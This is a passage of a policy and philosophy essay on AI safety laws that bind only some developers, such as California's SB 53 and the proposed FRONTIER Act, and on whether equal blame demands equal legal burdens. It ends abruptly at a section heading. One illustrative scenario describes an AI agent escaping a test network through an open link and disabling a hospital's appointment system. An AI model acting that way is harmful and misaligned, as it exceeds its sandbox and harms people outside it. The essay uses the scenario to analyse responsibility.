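# Targeting legal obligations at some firms when others are equally blameworthy

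## Safety laws that bind only some AI developers, and the complaint against them

Selective laws, which impose a duty on one class of actors but not on others implicated in the same harm, are common. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, the main federal statute against discrimination at work, binds only employers with fifteen or more workers, so an employer with fourteen can reject an applicant for a discriminatory reason without violating it. Recent AI safety laws are similarly selective. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed rules against the most serious risks from AI, and the heaviest duties apply to a few large developers. Many other firms that may contribute to the same risks are exempt.

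A covered firm (one bound by a given law) may object that an exempt firm has behaved no better. It may ask what justifies binding only one of two developers that risk the public's safety in the same way and for the same reasons.

### Training compute and frontier models

Developers train a large AI model by having a computer process a very large body of text and other data and gradually adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, which engineers usually count in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. By that rule, a model with one trillion parameters, all active on every token, needs 9.6 × 10^25 operations to train on 16 trillion tokens and 1.02 × 10^26 to train on 17 trillion.

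The American laws set their compute threshold at 10^26, which falls between those two nearly identical models. A general-purpose model above the threshold is a frontier model, and a person or firm that has trained one, or begun to, is a frontier developer. The definition does not depend on what the model can do, and how closely compute corresponds to danger is an empirical question.

### The laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

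California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, imposes some duties on every frontier developer and more on "large" ones, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, instead selected developers by how much they had spent on training compute. Amendments in March 2026 replaced that test with California's revenue threshold.

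| Law | Who is bound | Main duties | Penalties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | All: a transparency report with each new model, and incident reports within 15 days. Large: publish and follow a safety framework | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | 1 January 2026 |
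| New York, RAISE Act as amended | The same two lines | Close to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also register with the state | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Providers of general-purpose models, presumed to qualify above 10^25 operations | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |

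Illinois's SB 315 is similar, but it is the only one of the three state measures to require third-party audits, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a June briefing from the law firm DLA Piper. Governor JB Pritzker had not yet signed it at that time, though by July congressional staff were listing it among the state statutes on the subject.

The European threshold of 10^25 operations is ten times lower than the American one and has no revenue test, so a small company that trains a big enough model has the full set of duties. It is also less rigid, because a provider whose model passes it can try to persuade the European Commission that the model poses no systemic risk (roughly, a risk on the scale of the whole EU market, arising from the most advanced capabilities). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing such a risk. The American states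 have given their officials no such power over individual models.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has passed nothing comparable. The leading proposal in the House is H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists three sponsors from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

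The bill's lowest tier covers every frontier developer, regardless of wealth. Each must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, covering the model's intended uses, its restrictions and the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a kind the bill lists, such as one in which the model helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. Developers must report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's parameters, to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger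 of death or serious injury, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

The middle tier covers "large" developers, meaning those that in the preceding 36 months had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, counting their affiliates. They must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which sets out how they will identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks. An independent auditor checks each year whether they have followed it. They must also register with the Under Secretary, pay a fee, name their principal owners and report quarterly on the risks of models they use internally.

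Only "very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO). This is an outside body that the Under Secretary licenses and that reports at least twice a year. The auditor in the middle tier checks whether a firm follows its own rules, while an IVO judges whether those rules and the firm's safeguards are good enough. The bill's standard is that a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk.

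A developer has to pass both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a tier, which can produce odd results. Suppose two developers have trained equally powerful models by the same methods. Over three years, Firm A had $5.2 billion in revenue and spent $10.5 billion on AI development, while Firm B had $4.8 billion in revenue and spent $14 billion. Only Firm A needs an IVO. A third developer, funded by investors and with $40 million in sales, would stay in the bottom tier even if it had spent more than A and B combined.

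The bill requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold to cover all developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and no others, and to review the thresholds at least every two years. But the Under Secretary could only raise a threshold, not lower it to cover a firm below it that turned out to be dangerous.

Some of the bill's strongest provisions apply to frontier developers regardless of wealth. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, written for the July version, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict any frontier developer's model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. The maximum for breaching the transparency and verification duties is $1 million per violation per day.

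The sponsors present the tiers as a virtue. "Not every AI developer should be regulated the same way," said Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He described the targets as a "handful of companies". His argument supports treating firms differently when they differ, but it doesn't apply to A and B, which differ only in their accounts.

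At the beginning of December 2026 the bill had not become law, and Trahan was rewriting it. She released a new section-by-section summary on 19 November, but the full text had still not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The main change the article reported is that the federal rules would become a floor, so more protective state laws would survive. The July version would have barred states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems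 help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him. The bill will lapse if it is not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which Democrats will control the House.

The shift to a floor affects which firms are exempt, because a state could then require Firm B to have a verifier like Firm A's. The July text would not have allowed this.

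### The actors left out

Smaller developers are the most obvious exempt group. A company that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations has no duties under SB 53, the RAISE Act or the FRONTIER Act, however carelessly it works. It does have duties in Europe, where requirements on technical documentation and copyright apply even to general-purpose models well below the systemic-risk line. It also remains subject to ordinary negligence, fraud and consumer protection law, which the FRONTIER Act would leave in place.

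Firms that modify other people's models are harder to classify. A company might take a frontier model whose parameters are public and, for a tiny fraction of the original cost, train away its refusals to help with weapons. California and the federal bill both count later fine-tuning towards the 10^26 total, but neither specifies whether a firm that adds a small final amount of compute has itself "trained" a frontier model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a modifier takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original, but most modifiers use far less. The FRONTIER Act would still cover some of them, because an emergency order against a model extends to versions that anyone makes by altering the model's parameters, unless the order provides otherwise.

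The frontier laws place almost no obligations on deployers, the businesses that use a model in settings such as hospitals and banks. Other laws do cover them. The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, which will bind deployers as well as providers. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that covered both, then replaced it in May 2026 with one built around notices. The privacy group EPIC complained that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to regulate deployers and users.

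Training a frontier model requires a great many specialised chips, but the companies that sell these chips or rent them out through the cloud have no safety duties under any of these laws. They are, however, subject to export controls. Lau and colleagues describe the US Commerce Department's approval of Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, and an interim rule of 16 November 2026 aimed at Chinese developers who rented restricted chips through data centres abroad. These controls govern who gets the computing power, and a supplier does not break them merely by selling to a reckless American developer.

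The federal bill protects outside evaluators from most lawsuits over AI catastrophes, which is better for them than an exemption. An IVO needs a licence, must stay independent of the AI industry and may not knowingly misrepresent its findings. In return, under the U.S. House of Representatives text, nobody can sue it for losses from a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, except over death or serious physical injury caused by its willful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. An evaluator that negligently approved a dangerous model could lose its licence but would not have to compensate the victims.

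The bill deals with investors mostly through disclosure. A privately held large developer would have to disclose everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it. An emergency order against the developer would also apply to any owner with enough control to count as an affiliate. Investors in frontier models otherwise have no safety duties, and company law ordinarily limits their loss to the sum they invested. Securities law governs what the company tells investors and does not set their duties to the public.

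An "exempt" company is therefore exempt only from a particular duty. It can be free of one statute and still bound by others, so a fair comparison between two firms has to include what other laws already require of each.

### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models (those above 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost) to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. It would also have put some duties on companies that supplied the computing power, so it was in one way less selective than its successors. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, before any of the American laws took effect, and objected to its selective coverage.

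In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued, in effect, that the bill was both underinclusive and overinclusive. It selected models by cost and computation, which he contrasted with evaluating a system's "actual risks". He argued that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller and specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

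Governor Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, though it uses the same compute threshold and adds a revenue threshold. This was partly a reversal, since his worry about small dangerous models applies equally to SB 53. But SB 53 imposes a much lighter burden. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and would have forbidden the release of one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 mostly requires developers to disclose information and follow the frameworks they publish. It also directs a state agency to recommend updates to the definitions each year, which partly meets his 2024 demand that the rules keep pace with the technology. One can coherently accept a crude threshold for a light duty but not for a heavy one. Newsom didn't make that argument in his veto message, however, because he objected to where the threshold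 fell and not to how heavy the duties were.

### The complaint as an argument

The covered firm's objection, with A for the covered firm and B for the exempt one, goes like this:

1. A and B are equally to blame for a risk.
2. The law burdens A and does not burden B.
3. Equal blame calls for equal legal burdens.
4. So the law wrongs A.

The second premise is easy to check against the statutes, provided that "burdens" refers to a specific duty. The first is harder to establish, because blame depends on what each firm knew, what precautions it took and what alternatives it had, and these may differ between two firms with identical compute totals. The third is the main moral claim. It assumes that a legal burden of this sort is a response to blame, as a punishment is, but a duty to publish a safety framework is not obviously a response to anything A has done. Someone could also accept all three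 premises and agree that the law is flawed because B escapes by luck, yet deny that this flaw wrongs A. A defender of the argument therefore needs to explain why B's escape gives A a grievance.

This complaint often accompanies a different one, that the law leaves the public unprotected against B. The two complaints have different remedies. Repealing the law would resolve A's complaint, because A and B would then be equally free of its obligations, but it would leave the public unprotected against A as well.

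The public's concern and A's complaint also depend on different facts about B. Suppose B is as reckless as A, but by luck its model is too weak to hurt anyone. The public has little to fear from B, but A can still complain that B behaved just as badly. Now suppose B took every reasonable precaution and still released something dangerous. The public has a strong reason to want the law to cover B, but A has no complaint under the argument above, because the first premise is false.

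Newsom's message belongs to the second kind. He was concerned that people would feel safe when they were not, and that concern applies whether the developers of small, dangerous models are blameless or reckless. When he mentioned a burden on the covered firms, he objected that it was heavy for trivial uses, which would be true even if no firm were exempt. A large developer that cites him in support of its own grievance has to supply the third premise itself. If it takes the grievance to court, it will also have to restate it under constitutional or EU doctrine, where equal blame is not the usual test.

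## Legal responsibility and moral responsibility

The covered firm argues from equal blame to equal legal burdens. That step looks short partly because English uses one word, "responsibility", for both. H.L.A. Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher, illustrated the word's different senses in an essay that he reprinted in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). He told a story about a drunken sea captain who loses his ship, changing the meaning of "responsible" almost from one sentence to the next. *Hart on Responsibility*, a later book about his work, lists the four senses he identified: role-responsibility, causal responsibility, liability-responsibility and capacity-responsibility.

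### Hart's four senses in one accident

Suppose a developer gives an AI agent a hacking exercise inside a test network that should have no connection to the internet, but an engineer has left one open. The agent gets out through it and disables a hospital's appointment system for two days.

The developer's head of testing had role-responsibility for keeping the network sealed, a duty that came with her job whether or not anything went wrong. The engineer, the agent and even the open link had causal responsibility for the outage because they helped produce it. A cause need not be at fault, as with the winter storms that Hart's captain blamed for the wreck of his ship. Legal liability-responsibility concerns who must pay or suffer a penalty. The company may be liable to the hospital even though none of its directors knew about the link. Hart also recognised a moral form of liability-responsibility,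 which covers deserving blame and owing amends.

Capacity-responsibility is the ability someone needs before it makes sense to blame them. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces Hart's idea back to Aristotle and divides it into the cognitive capacity to grasp what bears on an action and the volitional capacity to direct one's own behaviour. The engineer had both, unless she was delirious with fever that day. We can say that the AI agent caused the outage without settling whether it has either capacity.

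The covered firm's complaint depends on two of these senses. Its first premise, that A and B are equally to blame, is about moral liability. But SB 53 mostly gives A a role, which is to write a safety framework, follow it, and report incidents. People are given roles for many reasons unrelated to blame, as when a company appoints an engineer as head of testing.

### Whether a company can deserve blame

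The capacities Hart describes are those of a human being, and it isn't obvious that a company has them. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a company can have them. On their account, a company is fit for blame if it faces morally significant choices, can form judgements about its options, and controls which one it takes.

List and Pettit argue from the way groups make decisions that a company's judgement is more than the sum of its members' judgements. They use examples like this one. Three directors are deciding whether to release a model, and a company rule allows release only if the tests were adequate and the safeguards work. The first director believes both, the second trusts only the tests, and the third trusts only the safeguards. If they vote on each question separately, both pass by two to one and the company releases the model, although two of the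 three directors think it should not. Blaming only the individuals could then leave some of the blame with nobody.

The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez has long argued, contrary to List and Pettit, that only people form intentions and carry them out. He concludes that a corporate "intention" is a metaphor and the blame belongs to whoever acted. If he is right, "firms A and B are equally to blame" can only be a claim about their directors and staff. The AI laws place duties on companies, and on his view those duties couldn't be a response to the companies' own blame. List and Pettit's view is more favourable to the covered firm, so it is the fairer one to assume when testing the firm's complaint.

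### Why courts and moral critics use the idea differently

Peter Cane, an Australian legal scholar, argued in *Responsibility in Law and Morality* (2002) that legal and moral ideas of responsibility shape each other but serve partly different purposes. Two friends can leave open how far each is to blame for a ruined holiday, but a judge who hears the hospital's claim must decide whether the developer pays, and how much. The Australian judge David Hodgson (2002), in a *Book Review* of Cane's work, describes how the need to decide cases has produced detailed legal rules where morality can offer only "vague and indecisive generalities".

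Cane distinguishes historic responsibility for past conduct from prospective responsibility for future tasks and duties. He also rejects the theory that responsibility always depends on the quality of the agent's will. In his view, it is a relation between the agent, the victim and society. Sharing risks and losses fairly may therefore mean that someone who meant no harm and took reasonable care has to pay.

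Hodgson accepted much of this but thought that Cane underrated mental fault. Cane treats negligence as a failure to meet the standard of a reasonable person, with no mental element. Hodgson replied that people usually fall short of that standard because they have actually failed to take care, which is a kind of choice. He added that how a society distributes risks can change who is at fault. Once a statute requires A but not B to report serious incidents, A's deliberate silence defies a legal duty, while B's silence about an identical incident does not, though it may do as much damage. Two equally blameworthy firms can therefore become unequally blameworthy because the law binds only one of them.

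Hodgson also objected that Cane gave too little weight to predictability, especially people's need to know in advance how to avoid legal sanctions. A developer can calculate before a training run whether the run will exceed 10^26 operations, but not whether the developer is about to become as blameworthy as its worst competitor. A statute that tracked blame exactly would be very hard to obey, so legislators have a reason to use another test even if they care about blame.

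### Liability without blame

English law sometimes imposes liability without fault. For example, a person who lets polluting matter enter controlled water commits an offence even if he could not reasonably have known that he was doing so. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, considers this unjust because a conviction condemns the defendant as a wrongdoer as well as costing him money, and a faultless person doesn't deserve condemnation.

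The same objection has much less force in civil law, where a company can be made to pay without anyone judging it morally blameworthy. Under vicarious liability, an employer generally has to pay for harm that an employee negligently causes in the course of her work, however carefully it chose and supervised her. In the hospital case, this could make the developer pay for the engineer's mistake. Somebody has to bear the cost of the outage, and it seems reasonable to choose the company that ran the exercise over the hospital, which had no part in it.

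Legislators also have a practical motive for strict criminal liability, which Duff sets out without much enthusiasm. It is easy to prove that a shopkeeper sold unsafe food and much harder to prove that she knew, or should have known, that it was unsafe. If prosecutors had to prove this, trials would be longer, more guilty people would escape conviction and the law would deter fewer people. Britain's Food Safety Act 1990 compromises by requiring the prosecution to prove only the sale of unsafe food, but letting the shopkeeper escape conviction if she proves that she took all reasonable precautions.

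Duff describes this as strict answerability without strict liability. Someone who is answerable owes an explanation, and is liable if the explanation is too poor to spare them blame or conviction. He points out that ordinary morality is already strict about answerability. Someone who knocks over a neighbour's vase owes an explanation even if a running child pushed him into it.

Incident reporting in the AI laws works similarly. A developer must report a serious incident to officials before anyone has shown that it was careless, and its account may clear it completely. But the covered firm also has a real complaint. If B has the same kind of incident, it morally owes the public the same explanation, but the law doesn't require it to give one.

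### Blame without liability

Conduct can also be morally blameworthy without being a crime or other legal wrong. In England a person commits criminal damage only if he intends the damage or is reckless about it, so someone who carelessly breaks a vase may deserve blame without being a criminal. Similarly, an AI developer behaves badly if it releases a model knowing that its safeguards do not work, even if by luck nobody uses the model to do harm. But a negligence claim requires a loss, so unless a statute forbids the release itself, the developer may have committed no legal wrong.

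Legislatures often deliberately leave blameworthy conduct unregulated. One reason is that blame is hard to prove, since it depends on what a firm knew and which precautions it rejected, and the evidence is in private messages and unpublished test results. Collecting that evidence is intrusive, especially when the firm is a few people working from someone's home. Investigations also cost both sides money and produce errors, the number of which depends heavily on how common the wrongdoing is.

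Suppose that five of 500 small developers are reckless, as are five of ten large ones. An inspection detects 90 per cent of reckless firms but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of careful ones. Inspecting all the small developers would catch four or five reckless firms and wrongly flag about 25 careful ones. Inspecting the large developers would also catch four or five reckless firms, but would probably flag no careful ones. A legislature could therefore condemn recklessness equally in both groups and still reasonably inspect only the large developers.

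These reasons explain why a law might leave out hundreds of small developers, but they do little to explain why it would leave out the multibillion-dollar Firm B in the earlier example, which inspectors could examine about as easily as Firm A.

Legal moralists give blame a larger role in deciding what the law should do. Michael Moore, in *Placing Blame* (1997), argues that culpable wrongdoing gives the state a reason to punish because the wrongdoer deserves it, whether or not punishment prevents anything. This is probably the most favorable theory for the covered firm. If blame is itself a reason for legal action, equal blame is an equal reason to act against A and B. But Moore allows other considerations, such as the value of liberty and the cost of enforcement, to outweigh that reason, and these can differ between two equally blameworthy firms. His theory is also about criminal punishment,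 and a duty to publish a safety framework is not a criminal punishment.

Liberal critics deny that wrongdoing alone justifies criminal punishment. In *Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, Feinberg (1987) describes the liberal position as one that gives no legitimate role to "the enforcement of morality as such". On this view, the criminal law exists to prevent harms and nuisances. Patrick Devlin, an English judge, revived a question from James Fitzjames Stephen's 1873 attack on John Stuart Mill, asking why, if only harm matters, anything else should affect how severely the law punishes different crimes. Courts plainly consider moral gravity when they sentence. Hart replied that a liberal can consider moral gravity in deciding how severely to punish conduct without using it to decide which conduct to punish, because these are separate questions. The reply seems sound, though it concedes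 that blame has some legitimate place in the law.

Moore and the liberals would agree about much of AI policy, because a reckless developer whose model could help kill thousands of people is both a wrongdoer and a danger. They would disagree about an equally reckless developer whose model is too weak to hurt anybody. Moore's theory gives the state a reason to punish that developer, while a liberal would see little harm to prevent. The recent AI laws address catastrophic risk, so the liberal account explains their purpose better.

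### Four kinds of legal burden

A burden that the law places on A but not on B could be anything from filling in a form to serving a prison sentence. There are at least four kinds of burden to distinguish, because they depend on fault to different degrees.

| Burden | What triggers it | Is fault necessary? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to act | Belonging to a class, such as developers above a threshold | No | Publishing a safety framework, reporting an incident, undergoing an audit |
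| Duty to compensate | Causing a loss | Usually, but not under strict or vicarious liability | Paying the hospital for its two-day outage |
| Civil penalty | Breaching a legal duty | Depends on the statute | Up to $1 million when a large developer violates SB 53 |
| Punishment | Conviction for a crime | Normally | Prison for someone who deliberately uses a model to attack a hospital |

The premise that equal blame calls for equal burdens is most plausible for punishment, because punishment expresses condemnation, though whether unequal punishment wrongs the person punished more is a separate question. The premise is less plausible for compensation, which also depends on who suffered a loss and how large it was. Two equally careless drivers can owe very different sums because one hit a lamp post and the other hit a sports car.

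The objection that the law should treat equally blameworthy firms alike is weakest for duties to act, such as duties to publish, report and undergo an audit. These apply to firm A because of what it builds and, under some laws, how much it earns. Fault matters only if A breaks one of them. A civil penalty is then for something A has done since the law took effect and that firm B has not done, because B had no such duty to break.

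The proposed FRONTIER Act is somewhat harder to fit into this classification, because satisfying one of its outside verifiers is much more demanding than publishing a document. But B's smaller revenue would not exempt it from the bill's harshest measure, the emergency order against a model.

### Whether a preventive duty accuses anyone

A defender of selective laws can answer that nobody has accused the covered firm of anything. A hospital that keeps radioactive material has to register it and admit inspectors, and nobody thinks worse of the hospital for that. Duff gives two reasons for requiring fault before conviction, and both are weaker here. The first is that conviction condemns people, which a registration requirement does not do. The second is that conviction lets the state impose hardship on people, so they should have a fair chance to avoid it. Developers have that chance under SB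 53, since they can avoid the penalties by complying and most of the duties by training smaller models.

The covered firm, A, might reply that the public will read a list of regulated companies as a judgment about which companies are dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to set thresholds meant to cover only dangerous developers, so including A would amount to an official finding that A is dangerous, and omitting its competitor B might look like official assurance that B is safe. A would also have to publish its assessments of how its models might contribute to a disaster. A customer comparing the two companies would find pages of hazards from A and nothing from B, even if B had worse safeguards.

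Targeted obligations may carry some stigma, but they label a firm as dangerous rather than guilty, and developers' own behaviour suggests that the stigma is modest. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), a commentary for GovAI, Williams and Freund count twelve companies that have adopted frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, beginning with Anthropic in 2023. Firms would be unlikely to publish such frameworks voluntarily if doing so amounted to admitting guilt. This is weaker evidence about compulsory audits, because a company that writes its own framework also chooses how to describe itself.

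Firm A has a stronger objection to the cost of the obligation than to its stigma, because auditors and compliance staff are expensive whether or not anybody feels accused. But this objection does not depend on the firms being equally blameworthy. A could make it even if both firms were blameless, just as a shopkeeper could object to a tax that her equally honest competitor escapes. To answer it, a legislature has to show that it had a good reason for placing the cost on A. One possible reason is that A is the firm best able to prevent the harm, which can be true even if A is not at fault.

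### What an exemption leaves in place

A firm that a safety statute doesn't cover must still take reasonable care. Suppose Firm B's model contributes to an injury. The victim can sue B for negligence if she can show that B owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable developer would, and so caused her injury. The fact that SB 53 did not apply to B is no defence. American courts generally treat full compliance with a safety statute as evidence of reasonable care, not conclusive proof, and B cannot offer compliance as evidence because the statute did not cover it.

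The selective law may indirectly raise the standard B must meet. If the covered firms' published frameworks all describe a certain test for dangerous capabilities, a victim's lawyer can ask why B did not run it. On the other hand, breach of a safety statute often helps to prove negligence, and only A has a statutory duty to breach, so the victim might find A easier to sue.

Negligence law is a poor substitute for the missing duties when the harm is very large. It applies mainly after the damage is done, and the victim may struggle to prove that the developer caused the damage if a criminal used the model to do it. A company with $20 million in assets can also lose at most $20 million, whether its model does $20 million of damage or $2 billion, so its owners have less financial reason to prevent the larger disaster than its size would suggest.

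An exemption does not grant moral permission either. An employer with fourteen workers is too small to be covered by Title VII, but it still wrongs an applicant it turns away because of her race. Legislatures exempt small firms for reasons that have little to do with innocence. Similarly, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must prove their systems safe, "with an effort to spare smaller AI developers from unnecessary compliance burden". Avoiding that burden is a reason to excuse a small company from paperwork, but the company is still morally obliged to check whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon, and to withdraw the model if it can.

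### The plea that rivals are not bound

If exempt firms keep their moral duties, covered firms presumably do too, and neither can escape those duties by pointing to the other. But a company may argue that its rivals' freedom changes what it ought to do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made this kind of argument in February 2026 when it dropped a pledge to pause.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind the models' capabilities. Many people took this commitment to be unconditional, but Williams and Freund point out that it allowed one exception, for an "extreme emergency". The second version had a broader exception, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic could lower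 its safeguards if a competitor had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, because the extra risk from Anthropic would then be small. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the general pledge. Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions match theirs. "Highly capable" roughly means able to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Version 3.4, from July 2026, still lists the appendix on competitors.

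The company's main reason was that the danger depends on what every leading developer does. It argued that if one paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

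Competition was only part of the explanation. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, writes in his personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that he mainly wanted to correct design flaws. The old policy implied that Anthropic would need to protect its models from state-backed hackers once they reached capabilities that its leaders thought reasonably likely within two years. He saw no way to do this in time without a pause, or something close to one, that could last years. He also doubted that a unilateral pause would persuade anyone. Anthropic had strengthened its protections against weapons misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low, and more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused on such evidence might seem to be raising a false alarm. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops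 Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, thought Anthropic was going into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities.

The critics accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise, a moral charge that can be true even if the company violated no statute. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He still thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz similarly argues that even if the change was correct, people had relied on the pledge, and the company should bear the consequences of withdrawing it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader wrote that people had made career decisions because of the pledge, and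 another complained that the debate was ignoring the leaders' financial stake in the company. Karnofsky replied to the first that such claims probably had some truth, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more favourable. They still think that dropping the pledge makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But they prefer an honest policy to one that the company would not have followed.

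On Duff's distinction, "our rivals are not bound" is an answer rather than a denial of responsibility, and it can be a good or bad one. A driver who damages a parked car may be justified if he swerved to avoid a child, but not if he swerved to avoid a snail. Anthropic's answer would justify releasing a dangerous model only if rivals were really going ahead and Anthropic's own release added little risk or did enough good to outweigh that risk. The second version of the policy came close to requiring this. Mowshowitz objects that under the third version Anthropic could cross a threshold first, even if the added risk was not small. Anthropic says that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so its argument is better as a reason not to promise a pause in advance than as a defence of any particular release.

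Anthropic's argument that pausing alone could leave the world less safe is also of little use to a covered firm that resents a disclosure law. The firm could borrow it only by showing that being the only one to publish a safety framework would leave the world less safe too. Anthropic's own conduct suggests otherwise, since the revision that dropped the pledge also committed it to new disclosure without waiting for its rivals, including a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The company preferred that outside bodies govern all the relevant frontier developers, which would mean extending the law to B. Williams and Freund think that, by its own logic, it should be campaigning harder for that.

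## When two firms are equally to blame

The covered firm's argument starts from the premise that it and an exempt firm are equally to blame for a risk. Showing that their models are equally dangerous doesn't prove this, since one firm may have ignored test results that revealed the danger while the other ran the best tests available and didn't find it.

### What raises or lowers blame

Five factors matter most in judging how much a firm is to blame. Its causal contribution is how far its conduct caused the harm or made it more likely. Its knowledge includes what it would have learned from reasonable checks, since a firm can't excuse itself by refusing to look. Control is the power to prevent the harm or stop it once it has begun. The burden of acting otherwise matters because a firm that skipped a two-hour check has a worse excuse than one that could have avoided the risk only by closing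 down. A light burden can also be a reason to place a legal duty on a blameless firm, but that is a separate argument. Motive matters because a firm that hides a flaw to protect its share price behaves worse than one that keeps quiet for a week so that engineers can repair the flaw before criminals learn of it.

These factors have no common unit. If A knew more about a danger but B contributed more to it, we can't subtract one from the other. Even when neither firm seems worse, they may not be equally to blame. If they were exactly equal, one more fault on A's side, such as ignoring another warning email, would make A worse than B. If we still couldn't say which was worse, they weren't exactly equal. Joseph Raz described this pattern in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) as the mark of incommensurable options, where neither is better and the two are not equal. He was writing about value, but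 the same thing happens with blame.

"Equally blameworthy" could therefore mean equal overall, equal on one factor, or merely not clearly different. To claim equal treatment, the covered firm needs to show that blame is equal overall. Equality on one factor isn't enough, since a saboteur and the engineer trying to stop him may know equally well that a dam is about to burst without being equally to blame. If two firms are not clearly different, A can fairly say that legislators have no grounds for calling it the worse offender. But it can't say that equal blame entitles it to equal treatment, because nobody has shown that the blame is equal.

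### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute in different ways to a government's decision, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. An AI disaster could be similar. One company makes the chips, another rents them out, a third trains the model and a fourth tests it, and each can truthfully say the disaster also required the others.

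Thompson rejected blaming only the person at the top, which excuses subordinates who could have objected, and blaming the whole group, which ignores the differences between its members. He preferred to judge people individually, by asking whether each person's act or omission contributed to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it. He gave little weight to the plea that somebody else would have done the same, which almost everyone in a competitive industry could make.

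On this approach, if developers A and B ignore the same warning, they can both be fully to blame. Robert Nozick denied in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that responsibility is like a bucket, with less left for others after one person takes some. B's guilt therefore does not reduce A's, and A can complain only about how the law treats the two of them.

### Blame for helping someone else do wrong

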